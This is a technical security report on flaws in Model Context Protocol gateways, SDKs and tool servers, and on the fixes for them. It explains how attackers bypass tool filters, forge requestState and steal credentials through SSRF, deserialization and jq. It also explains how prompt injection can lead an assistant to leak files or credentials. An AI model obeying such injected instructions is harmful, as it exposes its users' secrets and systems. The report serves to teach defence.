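Version 1.3.1 of the SDK fixed the problem with capital letters by switching to a different JSON decoder, but the new decoder had another flaw. It ignored a null character (an invisible character with the value zero) at the end of a field name. An attacker could include both the proper field and a second one whose name ended in a null character, and the decoder would keep whichever came last. GitHub (2026) published this second flaw on 19 March, and version 1.4.1 fixed it. Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported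 both flaws.

#### A gateway that rewrote the message

Doyensec also showed the effects of this kind of fault in the open-source Envoy AI Gateway, which used the Go SDK's decoder and another JSON library that ignored capitalization. GitHub's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026) describes a test in which a strict filter in front of the gateway blocked one forbidden tool.

The researchers first requested the forbidden tool openly, and the filter blocked the request. They then sent a message that named a permitted tool in the proper field and the forbidden one in a field whose name differed only in capitalization. The filter read the proper field and approved the call. The gateway treated the two fields as one and kept the second value. It then wrote a new message with the forbidden name in the proper field, and the tool server ran the forbidden tool.

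Because the gateway rewrote the message, the attack worked against a tool server that followed the rules. If the gateway had forwarded the message unchanged, a strict server would have ignored the odd field and run the permitted tool. The same fault affected requests for prompts and stored resources.

Version 0.6.0 of the gateway fixed the flaw. Doyensec recommended matching field names exactly, rejecting unknown fields in the protocol-defined parts of a message, and avoiding unnecessary rewriting. A gateway that has to change tool names or add information cannot easily avoid rewriting messages, but it can apply its access rules to the message it is about to send, so that it checks the same values the tool server will receive.

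The advisory rates this flaw as moderate, below the SDK flaw that contributed to it. The moderate flaw does no harm where the gateway makes all access decisions itself, based on its own parsing of the message, but it defeats a filter that a company may have added in front of the gateway as an extra precaution.

### A header that skipped the session check

GitHub's *MCP Gateway* (2026) explains that a header called `mcp-init-host` let callers choose where Kuadrant's open-source gateway sent `initialize` requests, which clients used to open sessions under earlier revisions of MCP. When the header was present, the gateway skipped its check of the caller's session token and replaced the request's destination with the one in the header.

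The only protection was a second header, `router-key`, which had to contain a shared value. There were two ways to find this value:

- If the administrator had not set one, the gateway used a default that anyone could read in its public source code.
- If Kuadrant's management software had installed the gateway, the value was a shortened SHA-256 hash of an identifier in the gateway's configuration. Anyone allowed to view that configuration could calculate it. The value also appeared in the command that started the gateway, where other programs on the machine may be able to read it.

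The hash gave no protection because its input was not secret. PKCE also publishes a SHA-256 hash, but the input is a long, secret random value.

An attacker with the shared value could reach any tool server registered with the gateway, including outside services. The request bypassed the component that enforces each user's list of permitted tools, so Bob would not need to disguise a forbidden call, and a stranger who could reach the gateway would not need an account. The advisory rates the flaw as critical and lists versions up to 0.6.1 as affected.

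The advisory calls this a "hair-pin" path, a term for traffic that a system sends out and receives back, so Kuadrant probably intended the header only for the gateway's own requests. A gateway can protect such a path by deleting internal headers from every external request. It should also generate a random key at installation and keep the normal session check.

### A web page that reaches a local gateway

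A stranger may be able to reach a gateway even if it runs only on Alice's laptop. CVE-2025-64443 made DNS rebinding possible against Docker's MCP Gateway, a program that runs tool servers and forwards calls to them. DNS rebinding exploits a disagreement about where a request is going.

Alice opens a page on `attacker.example`, or a site shows her a malicious advertisement. Browsers normally prevent scripts on one site from reading replies from another, and they tell sites apart by name. The attacker now changes the address behind `attacker.example` to `127.0.0.1`, which is Alice's laptop. When the script sends its next request to the same name, the browser treats it as a request to the same site, but it goes to the gateway on her laptop. The script can then read the reply and call any tool behind the gateway.

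The attacker can make the gateway use those tools' credentials without ever learning them. If the gateway's designers assume that everything on the laptop acts for Alice, they have no reason to make the gateway require a token.

According to GitHub's *Docker MCP Plugin and Docker MCP Gateway have DNS Rebinding vulnerability* (2025), the DNS rebinding flaw affected the gateway only when a user started it in one of its two web modes. The default mode, stdio, does not listen on the network. *CVE-2025-64443 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives the flaw a severity score of 7.3 and lists versions up to 0.27.0 as affected.

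According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-64443*, version 0.28.0 checks the host name in each request. This works because the browser still sends the name `attacker.example`, which is not a name for Alice's computer. The `Origin` check that MCP requires relies on the same information. Listening only on `127.0.0.1` would not have been enough, since the browser is on the same machine.

Other local servers had similar problems. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Go-Sdk package* lists a 2026 flaw in which the Go SDK left protection against DNS rebinding off by default. In another flaw, the SDK accepted requests from any website without checking the `Origin` header or requiring the body to be labelled as JSON. Browsers need a server's permission to send it JSON from another site, but not to send plain text. A page could therefore run a tool without DNS rebinding, although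 it could not normally read the result.

### State carried in the messages

Before July 2026, a client opened a session and received an `Mcp-Session-Id`, which it attached to every later request. A service that ran several copies of a tool server had to send each client back to the same copy or give all copies a shared record of sessions. Any copy can now answer any request, but information that the server once kept now passes through the client, the model or a cache.

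#### Request state returned by the client

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to delete three old drafts, and the tool server requires her confirmation. The server ends the call with an `input_required` reply, which contains the question and a string called `requestState`. The client asks Alice, then repeats the original call with her answer and the same string. A different copy of the server can then continue the task.

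A malicious client can change the string if it is readable and unprotected. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives an example in which the client changes the step number to skip the confirmation and replaces the three files with a system file. The risk is easy to overlook. The sample in the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) was plain Base64, which anyone can decode into a step number and three file names. The sample in the final specification is marked as protected.

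Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the string as if an attacker had written it. If it affects authorization, access to resources or what the tool does, the server must also be able to detect changes. One method uses a key that only the server's copies know:

```text
tag = HMAC-SHA256(server_key, state)
```

The server sends the tag with the state and recalculates the tag when the client returns it. A client without the key cannot produce the right tag for altered state. The tag does not hide the contents, so the server should also encrypt anything confidential. The server must also protect the key, since anyone who steals it can forge state for every user.

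A correct tag does not prevent Bob from submitting an unaltered string that the server issued to Alice. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that the protected state include the user, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request:

```json
{
  "step": "confirm_delete",
  "files": ["draft-1", "draft-2", "draft-3"],
  "user": "alice@example.com",
  "expires": 1796472000,
  "request": "[hash of the tool name and arguments]"
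}
```

The server compares each entry with the new request. Alice's own client could still submit the same string twice before it expires. This is harmless for a deletion but not for a refund, so for actions that must happen only once, the server has to record the strings it has accepted.

None of these checks proves that Alice agreed. Her client supplies her answer, so a malicious client can answer yes without asking her. The protected state only ensures that the answer applies to the three drafts the server asked about.

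Körbächer also warns against turning the returned string directly into program objects, which can let an attacker run code on the server.

#### Handles passed through the model

The model now passes handles, the strings that identify data a tool server has stored, from one call to the next. Alexander (2026) proposed this as the replacement for sessions in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*. The model can use handles from several tools together, but anything that influences the model may now influence which handle it sends.

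Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that an attacker who reads or plants a handle through prompt injection has a valid credential. This is true only if the server does not check the handle's owner against the caller's token. The same check stops Alice's assistant from putting her data into Bob's shopping cart. It does not help when injected instructions lead her assistant to misuse her own handle.

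Handles should also be hard to guess. A reference design from the Agentic AI Foundation uses 128 random bits, which rules out trying every possibility. Randomness doesn't protect a handle that has leaked into a conversation or log, so the ownership check is still necessary.

#### Cached results and outside schemas

Tool lists and stored resources now come with two caching instructions. `ttlMs` is how many milliseconds a result stays fresh, and `cacheScope` is either `public` or `private`. A gateway may cache a public result and serve it to other users.

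If a tool server wrongly marks a confidential document as public, the gateway may cache it when Alice reads it and later serve the copy to Bob. A separate token for each user would not prevent this, because Bob's request never reaches the service that would refuse it. The server must mark any response that depends on the user as private, and the gateway should check Bob's permission before it answers from the cache.

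Tool schemas can now contain references, written `$ref`, to definitions held elsewhere. If a gateway automatically fetched a definition from an outside address, a malicious tool server could make it request private pages on the company's network. The server's operator could also change the definition after the company had approved the tool. The Model Context Protocol forbids fetching such references automatically. It also recommends limiting a schema's depth and the time spent checking it, because a complicated schema could otherwise tie up the gateway.

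### How much of the work falls to developers

Zavodchik and colleagues argue that the stateless design leaves building critical security boundaries "entirely up to the developers". They point out that the specification requires servers to protect `requestState` but doesn't define a standard way to do it, and that clients can put anything in `_meta`. If a developer trusts a `_meta` entry that marks the caller as an administrator, any client can get administrator access.

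According to Backslash Security, sessions were tied to a user or connection and the protocol validated them centrally, whereas handles have no built-in link to anyone and each developer validates them differently.

This overstates the merits of the old design. The NSA had already observed that MCP left the link between session and identity to developers, and some got it wrong. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Envoyproxy/Ai-Gateway package* describes a flaw in which Envoy AI Gateway did not check who was resuming a session, so anyone who obtained a session ID could continue another user's session. Zavodchik and colleagues themselves consider the end of this kind of session theft an improvement.

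Shared software can also handle part of the new work. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, a built-in component of the official Python SDK protects every outgoing `requestState` and verifies it on return, so the developer's code receives only values that the server issued. The SDK also adds and checks the expiry time, the user and the link to the original request. Developers who write a server without such a component have to build these protections themselves.

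Ownership checks for handles are harder to automate because an SDK can't distinguish a handle from any other argument, such as a search term or a file name. Only the developer knows which strings refer to stored data and who owns that data, so the developer still has to write the check for every tool that accepts a handle.

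## How stored credentials leak and stored data runs as code

A broker has to store its credentials between tool calls. Suppose the administrator of Alice's gateway adds an API key for a new service through a form or a configuration file. The gateway saves the key, then later loads it into memory, attaches it to outgoing requests and, if its developers were careless, writes it to a log. An attacker who finds the key at any of these points can use it without signing in to the gateway.

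### Configuration files and chat logs

Many services accept only long-lived API keys, so users have to hand these keys to their tool servers. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, a 2025 post from a security company, describes two common ways of doing this. The first is the host's configuration file, which typically has entries like this one:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "issues": {
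      "command": "issue-server",
      "env": { "REPO_TOKEN": "[the token, in plain text]" }
    }
  }
}
```

The host runs the program listed under `command`, which is itself a risk, and passes it the token as an environment variable. Trail of Bits found that Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, stored the file containing these settings on macOS with permissions that let every account on the computer read it.

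The second way is to type the key into the chat and let the model pass it on. A malicious tool server may be able to take the key from the conversation, and the host may save the conversation to disk. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf stored conversations in files that other accounts could read.

A community-built server for the design service Figma had both problems. It accepted the user's token through a tool call, then saved it in a file that other accounts could read and, on some machines, change. An attacker who can change the file can replace Alice's token with one for their own Figma account, and her assistant will then save the company's designs there.

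Stricter file permissions would stop Bob from reading the file if he had an account on the same workstation, but they would not stop malware running under Alice's account. A backup program may also still copy the file to the cloud. Trail of Bits therefore recommends keeping credentials in the operating system's built-in encrypted store, such as the macOS keychain.

In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro found no way to make Claude Desktop read a key from a credential store. They wrote a small program that fetches the key when the host starts the tool server and passes it to the server as an environment variable. This removes the plaintext copy from the disk, but the running server still has one in memory.

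### Counts of exposed credentials

Trail of Bits gave examples but did not measure how common they were. Oliveira and Fiser collected the source code of 19,402 tool servers in 2025 and found that the developers of 9,294 (48%) recommended putting secrets in a `.env` file, a plain text file of environment variables. The figure measures advice to users, so it does not show how many secrets leaked. The other 52% were not necessarily safer, since the usual alternative was to write the secrets into a JSON configuration file.

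*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), an October study by the security company Astrix, covers more than 5,200 open-source servers. Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Astrix also reports that 79% of API keys reached the server through environment variables.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the valid secrets, and PostgreSQL connection strings made up 14%. A connection string usually contains the database's address, user name and password, so whoever finds one may need nothing else to get in.

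GitGuardian sells software that detects such leaks. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes that an earlier GitGuardian count depended on what its detectors recognized and how it removed duplicates. This count has the same limits, and it also leaves out private repositories and laptops. It is good evidence that thousands of people made this mistake, but it doesn't measure what share of MCP users did.

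In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for eight kinds of weakness, including insecure handling of secrets. The scanner flagged only 15.2% of the servers for any weakness, and a manual check confirmed 16 of 42 sampled findings about secrets. The 15.2% is far below Trend Micro's 48%, probably because the scanner looked for faults in code, while Trend Micro counted instructions to users. A server with clean code can still come with setup instructions to paste a key into a text file.

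Some developers publish their own keys in their server code. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, a 2025 study of encryption in tool servers, found a working key for Google's Gemini models in the code of a spreadsheet server. Anyone who copied the key could use the models at the developer's expense. The study also found a server that encrypted messages with DES, an old cipher whose keys are short enough for an attacker to try them all.

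### Secrets in memory and in use

Strong encryption protects a stored key only until the broker decrypts it to make a request. Environment variables are especially exposed at this stage because any code in the same process can read all of them, and child processes normally inherit copies. A fault in one minor feature can therefore reveal every secret the broker received at launch.

A broker can also hand a stored token to the wrong program. OSV's *CVE-2026-55837* describes a local helper in the tool server for dbt, a service that companies use to prepare data for analysis. Any program on the same machine could request the user's tokens from the helper. Because the helper accepted any host name, a web page could do the same by DNS rebinding. The tokens included a refresh token, which would give an attacker lasting access. Version 1.20.0 fixed the flaw.

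Tools that open files can also leak credentials. The import tool of mcp-memory-keeper, which stores notes for agents, opened any file the caller chose, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mcp-Memory-Keeper package* (2026). If the file was valid JSON, as many credential files are, the tool disclosed all of it. An injected instruction could lead Alice's own assistant to import such a file.

### Tokens in logs and tool results

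Splunk sells software that collects and searches logs, and its MCP Server app lets agents use it. In April 2026, Splunk (2026) disclosed that versions of the app below 1.0.3 let some users view other people's session and authorization tokens in clear text. The app wrote the tokens to `_internal`, the index where Splunk keeps its own logs. The flaw, CVE-2026-20205, has a severity score of 7.2.

To read the tokens, an attacker needed access to the log files, a role with access to the index, or the powerful `mcp_tool_admin` permission. By default, only administrators can search internal indexes, which limits the danger. But a company may have given support staff access to these logs to diagnose faults, without intending to let them act as other users. Encrypting the original credential store doesn't protect a usable token once it is in the log, and installing version 1.0.3 doesn't erase old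 log entries or backups.

Secrets can also leak through a tool server's replies. Suppose the gateway's request to the calendar service fails, and the error message includes the whole request with its `Authorization` header. If the tool returns that message, the client adds it to the conversation, and the credential reaches the company that runs the model. The model may then repeat the credential in an answer or pass it to another tool.

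*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that traces sensitive values through a server's code to logs, error messages, outgoing requests and tool results. The software found at least one such path in 1,317 of 10,655 servers (12.4%). The figure covers personal data as well as credentials, though credentials were the largest category of sensitive data in the servers. A path in the code doesn't prove that a secret ever passed through it. Developers can close many of these paths by returning only the fields the user needs instead of the service's whole reply.

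### Data that can construct objects

In the cases so far, the attacker reads something the broker stored. An attacker who can change stored data may be able to do more, depending on the format in which the broker saved it. Consider a record of when a credential expires, in plain JSON:

```json
{ "service": "calendar", "expires": "2026-12-31" }
```

An ordinary JSON parser can produce only text, numbers, true or false, null, and lists or objects containing these values. An attacker who changes a stored record can give the program wrong data, such as a wrong date. That may cause trouble, but the parser will not run anything in the record as code.

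Programs often work with richer objects, such as a date that can calculate how many days remain. Rebuilding such objects from stored data is called deserialization. A simplified format for this might look as follows:

```json
{
  "service": "calendar",
  "expires": {
    "construct": "datetime.date",
    "arguments": [2026, 12, 31]
  }
}
```

The program that reads this record looks up `datetime.date`, calls it with the three numbers and gets a date object. This is convenient, and harmless with this record, but it lets the record determine which code runs. If the program accepts any name, someone who can edit the record can make it start other programs by replacing `datetime.date` with a function that does so.

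The code that reads a record must check the name in it before constructing the object. If the code loads the record first and then checks that the result is a date, the attacker's function has already run.

Python's pickle format can call functions in this way, and the jsonpickle library does something similar with data that looks like JSON. Cybersecurity Help's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in Splunk Enterprise* (2026) describes a flaw in another Splunk app, Secure Gateway, which used jsonpickle to read records from a shared store. The flaw let a remote user run code. JSON records can therefore be unsafe to load, depending on the library that reads them.

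A file in a harmless format can also contain data in a dangerous one. In Splunk's AI Toolkit, a user with the mid-level "power" role could run code by loading a model file with pickle data inside a table of numbers. Splunk (2026) disclosed this flaw, CVE-2026-76395, in an August advisory that also covered a more serious flaw in the MCP Server app.

#### Splunk's credential management component

The more serious flaw, CVE-2026-76404, is in the part of the MCP Server app that manages credentials. That code deserialized stored data without checking that it was of the expected type. A user with Splunk's admin role could exploit this to run commands on the operating system. Splunk does not name the format or explain how an administrator would alter the stored data.

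The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.1, even though the attacker must already have administrator access, because exploiting it changes what CVSS calls scope. Scope changes when a flaw in one component lets an attacker damage something outside that component's control. A Splunk administrator manages Splunk, but an attacker who can run operating system commands can also affect other programs and read their credentials.

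The log flaw makes a useful comparison, because Splunk gave the two flaws identical ratings except for scope. The standard formula then produces these results, rounded up to the next tenth:

| Flaw | Scope | Impact | Exploitability | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-20205 | Unchanged | 5.873 | 1.235 | 5.873 + 1.235 = 7.108 | 7.2 |
| CVE-2026-76404 | Changed | 6.048 | 2.286 | 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.286) = 9.001 | 9.1 |

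CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76404* (2026) gives the same two subscores for the second flaw, rounded to 6.0 and 2.3. Most of the difference comes from exploitability, because the formula lowers the score less for requiring an administrator's account when scope changes. If the same people administer Splunk and the machine it runs on, the flaw gives them little access they didn't already have. It matters more where Splunk's administrators have no access to the machine, or where an attacker has stolen an administrator's password.

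MITRE's *Remote Code Execution (RCE) through Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) includes an assessment by the US agency CISA. On 20 August, the day after disclosure, CISA recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack.

Sources disagree about which versions had the flaw. Splunk's description covers all versions below 1.2.1, but its product table lists only the 1.2 series, and MITRE's record also starts at 1.2. *CVE-2026-76404* (2026), from sec-certs, lists 1.0.5, 1.1.0 to 1.1.3, and 1.2.0. Version 1.1.3 is therefore vulnerable according to sec-certs but not according to MITRE. All three sources give 1.2.1 as the fixed release, so it makes sense to upgrade from any earlier version or turn the app off.

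If Splunk's description is literally correct, versions below 1.0.3 had both flaws, so someone who could search the internal logs might have found an administrator's token there and used it to run commands on the machine.

### A filter that could read the gateway's keys

ContextForge, a gateway from IBM, lets developers attach a filter to a tool so that the gateway trims long results before returning them. The filters use jq, a small language for selecting and rearranging JSON. This one reduces a list of bug reports to their titles:

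```text
.issues[] | .title
```

jq also has a built-in value, `$ENV`, that contains the environment variables of the process running the filter. This is harmless on a developer's laptop, where the developer can already read those variables. In ContextForge, the filter came from a user but ran inside the gateway's process.

In September 2026, IBM disclosed the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-18486, with a score of 8.8. An attack has three stages:

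1. A user with developer privileges saves a filter that asks for the environment variables.
2. The gateway runs the filter and returns its own secrets, including cryptographic keys and the database login.
3. The user signs a token with the stolen key, naming an administrator as its owner. The gateway finds a correct signature and accepts the token.

If Bob had a developer account on such a gateway, he could make himself an administrator and remove the limits on what he may read. The Splunk flaw has a higher score, but many companies have more developers than administrators, so more people could exploit this one.

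The exposed variables also included the secret used to encrypt stored data. An attacker with both that secret and the database login can probably decrypt the credentials in the database. Version 1.0.8 fixed the flaw, which affected versions up to 1.0.7. Upgrading does not protect keys that someone has already copied, so IBM tells customers to replace them.

The same jq feature has caused security problems in other programs. PT Security's *Jq · Jq · CVE-2026-33981* describes how users of changedetection.io, a program that watches web pages for changes, could read its environment variables through a jq filter. If the owner had set no password, strangers could too. OpenClaw, an agent program, had a rule against reading the environment with jq's `env` command, but GitLab's *GHSA-jccr-rrw2-vc8h* (2026) explains that the rule did not cover `$ENV`.

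### Formats and filters that need a trusted author

Plain JSON is suitable for data from strangers because it cannot call a function or read an environment variable. An attacker can still supply false values or a file large enough to overload the parser, so the program has to check what it receives. A pickle file can call functions, and an unrestricted jq filter can read environment variables, so the safety of either depends on who wrote it. A broker should accept such input only from people who are already allowed to run code on its machine and see the secrets there.

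Developers sometimes try to make a powerful language safe by blocking its dangerous parts. This approach is weak because the developer has to think of every way to reach the same information, as OpenClaw's rule shows. Listing what is allowed works better, but only if the check covers the entire input. Splunk's MCP Server app restricted agents to a list of approved search commands, but in versions below 0.2.4, users could bypass the list by putting other commands in a nested search (Splunk, 2025).

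A company that only needs to pick fields from a result could replace jq with a list of field names. It would lose jq's ability to calculate and rearrange, but this seems minor for most tools because the model can rearrange the result itself.

If a broker must store complex objects, it can sign each record and verify the signature before deserializing, much as a tool server protects `requestState`. This fails if an attacker has read the signing key from the environment, or if the broker signs whatever a user submits. Data from the broker's own database is therefore not automatically safe, and the broker's designers have to consider everyone who can get data into it.

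### Requests to internal addresses

A web address can also be dangerous input. As mentioned earlier, authorization servers that fetch client metadata are at risk of server-side request forgery (SSRF). The problem is greater for tool servers because many of them exist to fetch things. Suppose Alice's gateway runs on a rented cloud machine and offers a tool that summarizes web pages. An instruction injected into a bug report leads her assistant to request a summary of the page at `169.254.169.254`.

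Many cloud machines use this address to get information about themselves, which on some machines includes temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. The gateway can reach the address even though a stranger on the internet can't. The tool fetches the reply and returns it to the model, and further injected instructions could have the model send it to the attacker. An attacker can obtain credentials this way even if nobody wrote them in a configuration file.

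*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) explains that blocking that one address is not enough, because an attacker can supply an ordinary web address that redirects to the internal one. An attacker can also use DNS rebinding, in which a domain name switches to an internal address after the server has checked it. The draft therefore requires the server to check the IP address when it connects and to repeat the check for every redirect it follows.

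Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Syed found SSRF in the tool servers of Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All of them had fixed it by October 2026. Five US federal government servers still had open findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

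Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) records that versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 checked the caller's input but followed redirects to any address. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and protection against DNS rebinding. JPMorgan's server had one document-fetching tool that accepted only approved domains and another that fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan introduced the flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project, which never fetched addresses supplied by callers.

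Syed had predicted in May that unrelated teams would keep making this mistake, and regards the five cases as confirmation. The cases show that large, well-funded organizations make it, but they don't indicate how common it is, because Syed went looking for the flaw. The available counts also differ. The security company BlueRock found that 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers were vulnerable, according to CloudSEK. In Kraishan's scan, the share cannot exceed 15.2%, because only that proportion of servers had any finding at all. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of the flaw. The risk also depends on where a server runs and what it can reach from there.

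In mcp-atlassian, a popular server for the work-tracking service Jira, callers could set the destination in a request header rather than in a tool's arguments. By default, the server did not authenticate callers when it ran over the web. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, notes that callers had to supply their own Jira token, so the server did not send the user's token to the attacker. An attacker could still make the server upload files from the user's machine, such as saved cloud keys, to an address the attacker controlled. Version 0.17.0 added checks on addresses and redirects.

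A misdirected request is worse if the server attaches its own credential to it. Splunk's August advisory describes a threat-lookup app that took the destination of authenticated requests from the caller's data, so a user with the right permission could have Splunk's tokens sent to an outside server. A broker should set the allowed hosts for each credential when an administrator stores it, and refuse to attach the credential to a request for any other host.

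Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reported in August that hackers were exploiting an SSRF flaw in MLflow, a platform for managing machine learning models, to steal cloud credentials. Like MCP brokers, MLflow can often reach such credentials.

Code that checks addresses can be faulty. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed an SSRF flaw, with a score of 9.2, in the two mcp-fetch-server functions that validate addresses. Version 1.2.0 fixed it. Syed recommends that the operating system or container also restrict outgoing connections, so that the server cannot reach internal addresses even if its own check fails.

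## How a server configuration starts a program

The configuration file that holds Alice's repository token also names a program for her host to run. An entry for a stdio server looks like this:

```json
{
  "command": "python",
  "args": ["issue_server.py", "--read-only"],
  "env": { "REPO_TOKEN": "[the token]" }
}
```

`args` lists the arguments for the program named under `command`. The host passes these values, with the environment variables in `env`, to an MCP SDK, which asks the operating system to start the program. The official Python SDK holds the values in a structure called `StdioServerParameters`, which the security company Cantina describes as a way of launching processes. A stdio configuration already contains a command, whereas the attacks during sign-in needed a bug that turned a web address into one.

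The client can check whether a program is a tool server only by starting it, sending a first MCP message and waiting for a valid reply. If the entry names a program that deletes files, the program will have deleted them by the time the client reports a failed connection.

The program normally runs with the same rights as the client. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats this as part of the design and states that a malicious stdio server can already run any code once someone starts it. It also states that the stdio transport is not a sandbox, and it leaves isolation to whoever runs the server.

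Alice gains no new power by writing an entry for her own laptop, since she could start the same program by hand. The same entry on her company's gateway starts a program on the gateway's machine, with the gateway's permissions. If Bob can add an entry there, he can run a program that reads the repository token and the database password.

### OX Security's search for exposed configurations

In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described this launch mechanism as a critical flaw in MCP itself and named the official SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post about OX Security's longer paper, lists ten official SDKs with the same behavior. OX Security's researchers then looked for applications in which an outsider could set `command` and `args`.

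In the simplest cases, a settings page accepted stdio servers. LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, gave a session token to anyone who asked, and the token was enough to add a server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports 915 publicly reachable copies, although LangFlow's developers intended it to run locally. Other products required an account, but accounts may be easy to get. The AI platform Bisheng let anyone register, according to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*. GPT Researcher, a research agent, could be at risk even on a private computer, because a malicious web page in the user's browser could send it a configuration.

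Letta AI, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered only web transports in its settings form, but its servers still accepted stdio. The researchers filled in the form, altered their own "test connection" request before it left their machine, and ran commands on Letta's production servers. DocsGPT, a documentation assistant, had the same fault. OX Security labels the DocsGPT attack "MITM" (man in the middle), a term that normally means intercepting someone else's traffic, but the attacker only has to edit their own request. Both companies have fixed their hosted services.

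Two further routes depend on the user's own machine. A coding assistant can edit its configuration after reading an attacker's text, and a user can install a malicious server from a public registry. The researchers submitted a harmless test version of such a server to 11 registries, and 9 accepted it.

The researchers ran commands on six live platforms, reported more than 30 problems to individual projects, and counted at least ten CVEs rated high or critical.

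#### The download and server estimates

The headline figures are much larger than six. According to flyingpenguin, the 150 million downloads include 73 million of Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million of the AI gateway LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, a library for building tool servers, which add up to 152 million. Since LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the Python SDK, installing either one can add two downloads to the total. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* also notes that automated builds and mirrors inflate such counts. The total is therefore a poor estimate of how many people run the software, and it doesn't measure how many let outsiders write a configuration.

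The estimate of 200,000 servers is based on 7,374 that the researchers found through the search engine Shodan. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* describes the larger figure, about 27 times the number found, as an extrapolation. Shodan cannot detect the stdio transport directly because it does not listen on a network, so the 7,374 are presumably web applications that can start stdio servers. Whether a stranger can make a particular application start one depends on its sign-in rules, as the differences between LangFlow and Bisheng show. The six platforms are stronger evidence than either figure because the researchers ran a command on them.

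### The dispute over who should fix it

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic replied that starting programs is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin, which reproduces the reply from the paper. OX Security says Anthropic called the behavior "expected", left input checking to developers, and did not object to publication. Anthropic later changed its security policy to recommend caution with stdio adapters.

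Other maintainers gave similar answers. LangChain said application developers are responsible, and FastMCP's maintainers said they were following the MCP specification. Some vendors replied that the commands run inside a sandbox, away from other customers' data. OX Security accepts this but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or to disguise the source of other attacks.

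The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* explains why the researchers kept pressing Anthropic in particular. The company gave MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025 but still maintains the reference SDKs, so it could change the code that other projects copy or import.

#### Anthropic's position

A transport that starts local programs has to start the program it is given. The SDK also has no good way to recognize a harmful program, since the command `python issue_server.py` looks the same whether the script lists bugs or steals keys. Sanitizing the command would not help, because an attack can consist entirely of ordinary characters.

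ARMO, another security company, adds that many other files on a developer's machine start programs. A task file can run a command when someone opens a folder in VS Code, and a software package can run a script during installation. The comparison works well for a laptop, where the developer chose the folder or package, but less well for LangFlow, where a stranger could submit the command to someone else's server.

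Leaving the problem to developers has also worked poorly so far. More than a dozen projects passed values from a form or a web request to the SDK. Some of their developers may not have realized that adding a tool server meant running a command, and OX Security complains that nothing in the SDK warned them.

#### What an allowlist would stop

Flowise, another tool for building AI workflows, did check its input, permitting only certain programs and removing special characters from their arguments. One of the permitted programs was `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages and has an option that takes a command as its value. The researchers put their command there, and Flowise ran it. Upsonic, a library for building agents, had a similar allowlist with the same weakness.

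Blocking that one option would not have made the allowlist safe, because Python runs any script it is given and `npx` can fetch and run a package that an attacker has just published. Removing these programs from the allowlist would make it safer, but it would break the many tool servers that start through them.

flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a gateway of his own, cites Flowise as proof that developers cannot carry this responsibility. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's answer. But a command allowlist is also one of the changes that OX Security wanted in the SDKs, and Flowise shows how little a list of program names achieves wherever it sits.

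A list of complete commands is much stronger. The user picks "issues" from a menu, and the application looks up both the program and its arguments, so no outsider supplies either. OX Security also suggested this version to Anthropic. It would have stopped the attacks on LangFlow, Letta and Flowise. However, users cannot add a local server that nobody prepared for them. That limit is acceptable for a company gateway but probably not for a desktop program, where the feature is meant for adding new servers.

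| OX Security's proposal | What it would stop | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Start programs only from a prepared manifest | Commands submitted through a form or web request | Changes to the manifest, or a malicious server listed in it |
| Allow only certain programs | Direct use of any other program | Harmful arguments to an allowed program, as at Flowise |
| Require a "dangerous mode" setting for variable commands | Developers exposing the feature without realizing it | Attacks on any application whose developer turns the setting on |
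| Require registries to verify and sign servers | Malicious servers from anonymous publishers | Malicious servers from a verified or hijacked publisher |

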